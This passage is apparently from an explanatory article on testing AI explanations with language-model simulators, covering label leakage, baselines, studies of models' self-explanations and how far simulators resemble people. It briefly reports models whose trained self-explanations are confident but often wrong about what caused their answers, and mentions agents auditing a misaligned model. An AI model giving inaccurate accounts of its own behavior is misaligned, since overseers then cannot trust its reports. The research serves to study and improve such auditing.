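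SHAP may even have misled people. The 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 35 to 48 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People can easily take a positive SHAP score to mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, which it does not imply. A program that learns only from feedback has no such assumption built in. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out cognitive biases, and they recommend using their method to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the people.

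These programs also started with no knowledge of the subject. A language model needs no separate training for each explanation, but it already contains a lot of information about films, jobs and loans.

### From prompt to score

ConSim tested explanations based on concepts, which are directions in a classifier's internal values. The explanations describe each concept by the words that activate it most. One of the classifiers sorted short biographies by occupation.

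The prompt first describes the task and, in some versions, lists the concepts that matter most for each occupation. It then shows 20 biographies with the occupation that the classifier assigned to each, sometimes with the concepts behind that decision. Finally, the simulator predicts which occupation the classifier will choose for each of 20 new biographies. The new biographies come without explanations, which could give the answer away. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's choices. The classifier is right on about half of the 40 biographies.

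Three simulators ranked the explanation methods similarly. But when the prompt used the real occupation names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores, and Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was not using them. The explanations clearly helped only after they replaced the names with neutral labels such as "Class_0". The researchers acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods in the same order.

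### Simulators that do not need the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up study from September 2026, investigated that suspicion. It used six collections of text and four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters, and added two other kinds of explanation, attributions and written rationales.

In the barest version of the test, the simulator saw only the task description, the class names and the texts to classify. It had no examples of the classifier's decisions and no explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A reader who always gave the true label would score 0.5, because the classifier was wrong about half the texts. Even a simulator that matched every one of the classifier's correct decisions would also have to match a share *m* of its mistakes to reach 0.7:

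0.5 + 0.5 × *m* = 0.7, so *m* = 0.4.

The simulators therefore made at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its decisions. The same texts probably mislead both. For example, a surgeon's biography that mentions only clinics and patients might look like a physician's to any reader. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal also did, does not stop a reader from guessing the model's outputs if the reader tends to make the same mistakes.

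Explanations added little to this. With three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised scores by one to three points. Written rationales produced no reliable gain with any of these three, and attributions did so with only one. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than with examples alone. Any two prompts with different contents led to the same prediction on 77 to 90 percent of the texts.

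Two methods that produced very different explanations also got the same average score. One explained how the classifier recognized dentists with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The other reported that "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" counted against the dentist class, which would do little to help anyone tell a dentist from a surgeon. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

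The clearest sign that simulators were answering the question themselves came from film reviews. Given only the task description, every simulator matched the true label on more than 90 percent of the reviews, but they matched the classifier on only about half. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" did not solve the problem and generally lowered scores across the datasets. Similar instructions had also failed in González and colleagues' study with people who saw no highlights.

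Small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information, and the study does not claim to prove that simulators ignored them. But gains were clearest for easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator is less able to infer the label without an explanation. This fits the idea that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge.

### Why hiding the class names fails

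Neutral labels stop a simulator from answering directly. It may recognize a dentist's biography, but without examples or explanations, nothing indicates whether dentists are Class_0 or Class_1, so its answer is a guess.

However, hiding the class names lets an explanation raise the score just by revealing what the labels mean. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* demonstrates this with a baseline whose only concepts are the class names. The simulator in effect learns that Class_0 is "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. This baseline still beat every real method, scoring an average of 2.2 points above the best of them and 13.8 points above no explanation. When the class names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points, which was not significant.

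This effect can be large for the lender's model. The loan officer who correctly predicts 90 of the 100 decisions without an explanation would average 50 if the decisions were called A and B, because they would have to guess which letter meant approval. The explanation "A means approve" would bring them back to 90, an uplift of 40 points. The explanation "The model chooses A for people with an income of at least 40 and debt under 10" would get the same uplift, even though it describes the model and the first explanation only translates the labels.

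Removing the class names from the explanations would not be enough, because "teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well as "dentist" does. The same problem casts doubt on ConSim's ranking, because the methods in the follow-up study differed visibly mainly when the labels were hidden. A high rank may therefore partly reflect how well a method's words reveal the labels.

The study recommends several changes:

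- Include more of the classifier's mistakes, to emphasize behavior specific to that model.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different selections of examples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
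- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from what it learned in training.

The baseline is easy to run and catches a specific error, so there is little reason to leave it out. The advice to prefer capable simulators is harder to follow, because a better model is also better at solving the task without the explanation. The simulators in this study were small, did not reason before answering, and had probably seen the public datasets in training. Larger models might use explanations more, or need them even less.

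### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

An August 2026 study, *Would this change your answer?*, used open-ended conversations instead of fixed classes, so there was no list of labels to leak. The study ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for unexpected behavior. The investigator then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behavior still occurred.

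In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the model to misinterpret the function.

Such experiments provide questions whose answers have been measured. The simulator read the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would substantially change the behavior, then judged whether the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. To test an explanation, they asked the model why it had behaved as it did and also showed its answer to the simulator.

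The researchers tested two models' explanations on five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the simulators' accuracy. They then trained both models to write explanations like the investigator's, naming causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. These explanations helped the weakest simulators but lowered the accuracy of the strongest.

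The trained models' explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. In a separate test, the researchers added a user's opinion to stories about personal conflicts, asked the model whether the storyteller was at fault, and then asked it to explain its verdict. The smaller trained model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 percent of the cases where it had not. The larger one distinguished the two kinds of case better, at 61 and 31 percent.

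A moderately accurate explanation can help a weak reader and hurt a strong one. Suppose an explanation points to the right answer for 70 of 100 claims. A weak reader who gets 60 right from the conversation alone gains 10 by following it, while a strong reader who would have got 80 right loses 10. Averaging the two results would make the explanation seem to have no effect, and neither result alone is its true score.

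Zero uplift is also hard to interpret. A true explanation may not help a strong simulator that can already infer the cause. A weak simulator may fail to connect the explanation to the question, because conversations are long and the explanation does not mention the exact edit being asked about. The researchers suspect that this measure understates how much the trained models had learned.

The same study tested three tools that read a model's internal activations, including the natural language autoencoders that had helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents investigate a misaligned model. None of the tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions, and results were similar with two other strong simulators. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit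 changed the behavior. Deliberate training often leaves odd concepts in a model's activations that stand out because nothing in the prompt explains them, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, which the simulator can already read.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported better results. Models' explanations of their own answers raised simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the simulators' mistakes. The gains remained when the researchers changed the simulators or the prompts. However, the models in that study classified cases using a table of features, so an explanation could name the few features that mattered, whereas the August study used behavior selected for being surprising. Both results can be right, and a good score on tabular decisions is weak evidence that a model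 can explain its surprising mistakes.

### Attributions and models' own reasoning

Automated tests also make it easy to compare explanations in very different forms. In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared attributions put into words with rationales that models wrote themselves. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini, the simulator, received a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

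A program produced the attributions by altering parts of the passage to find which affected the answer most. The findings were then put into a fixed template that gave the most important sentence, the most important word or both. In another version, a language model rewrote the same findings as fluent prose. The models' own rationales were either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a short justification written after it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the simulator predicted the model's exact answer.

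| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Fluent writing clearly did not help, which matters because people often find fluent explanations convincing. But some of the differences are hard to attribute to content, because the simulator seems to have responded to wording as well as information. The fourth-best gain for Llama came from a justification that often restated the important sentence, and adding one word to that sentence cut the justification's gain by almost half.

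The gains may also have come largely from the passage. In the study's formula, the simulator sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions, the answer and the explanation. An explanation that quoted the passage would therefore give the simulator facts it lacked. In one case, without an explanation, the simulator guessed that the model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. The model's reasoning mentioned that the passage described only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and the simulator correctly switched to predicting that the model would give no answer. It could have made this switch from what it had learned about the passage, without learning anything about the model.

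Two checks help separate these effects. In the first, randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy for Llama by about 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence the attribution selected, so the selection mattered. The second used one model's reasoning to predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 when predicting the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore also appeared for models that had not written the reasoning. Only the remaining quarter looks specific to Llama, so only that part is good evidence that the reasoning describes Llama's behavior.

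Changing the simulator also changed the results. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, step-by-step reasoning still raised accuracy for Llama by 17.9 points, but the most important sentence raised it by only 3.9. When both simulators read the most important sentence, they made exactly the same prediction for 29 percent of the questions. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps most is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much, if at all, attributions help.

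Even that lead may not extend to other tasks. In their January study, which used yes/no questions without a passage, Hong and Roth found no clear difference between reasoning and later justifications. With either simulator, the average gains differed by less than two points.

### How closely simulators resemble people

Prior knowledge distorts the results with both people and simulators, but researchers have more control over simulators. They can ask a simulator the same question with and without an explanation, and because it has no memory of the first attempt, any improvement cannot come from practice. They can also repeat a test with 50 selections of examples, as the September study did, or switch to a simulator with less prior knowledge. But they still cannot list all of a model's knowledge about dentists, or remove one belief and leave the rest intact.

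A researcher studying a particular human belief might tell the simulator to answer as a loan officer who is sure that lenders check job history. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) says that such prompts usually combine a description of a person with the material and questions that a participant would see. It questions whether the answers can replace those of real participants, though it acknowledges several studies in which the two agreed. When asked what lenders check, the simulated officer might name job history but drop that belief as soon as an explanation leaves it out, which a real officer might not do.

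According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers validate simulated participants in several ways, such as comparing the distributions of human and model responses or having people try to tell which texts a model wrote. In a test of explanations, simulated participants have to benefit from the same explanations as people do, not just sound human. They also have to benefit by a similar amount if the researcher wants to report uplift rather than a ranking.

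The evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues' trained programs identified the explanations that helped people in three tasks, but only where the differences were large. In Hong and Roth's January study, simulators gained far more from explanations than people did, partly because only the simulators could decline to guess. Explanations may also have helped people and simulators on different questions. People gained most when the follow-up question added relevant facts, but the stronger simulator gained relatively little on those questions because it already predicted many of the answers without an explanation.

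A developer who wants to use simulators in place of loan officers would therefore first have to test some officers on the same decisions and explanations. Agreement on film reviews or yes/no trivia would not be enough, because officers and simulators may differ in their knowledge of lending. If the intended reader is itself a language model, as when AI agents audit another model, the developer can skip this comparison and test that reader directly. The result may not carry over to other readers, since the same explanations might be useless or misleading to a stronger auditor.
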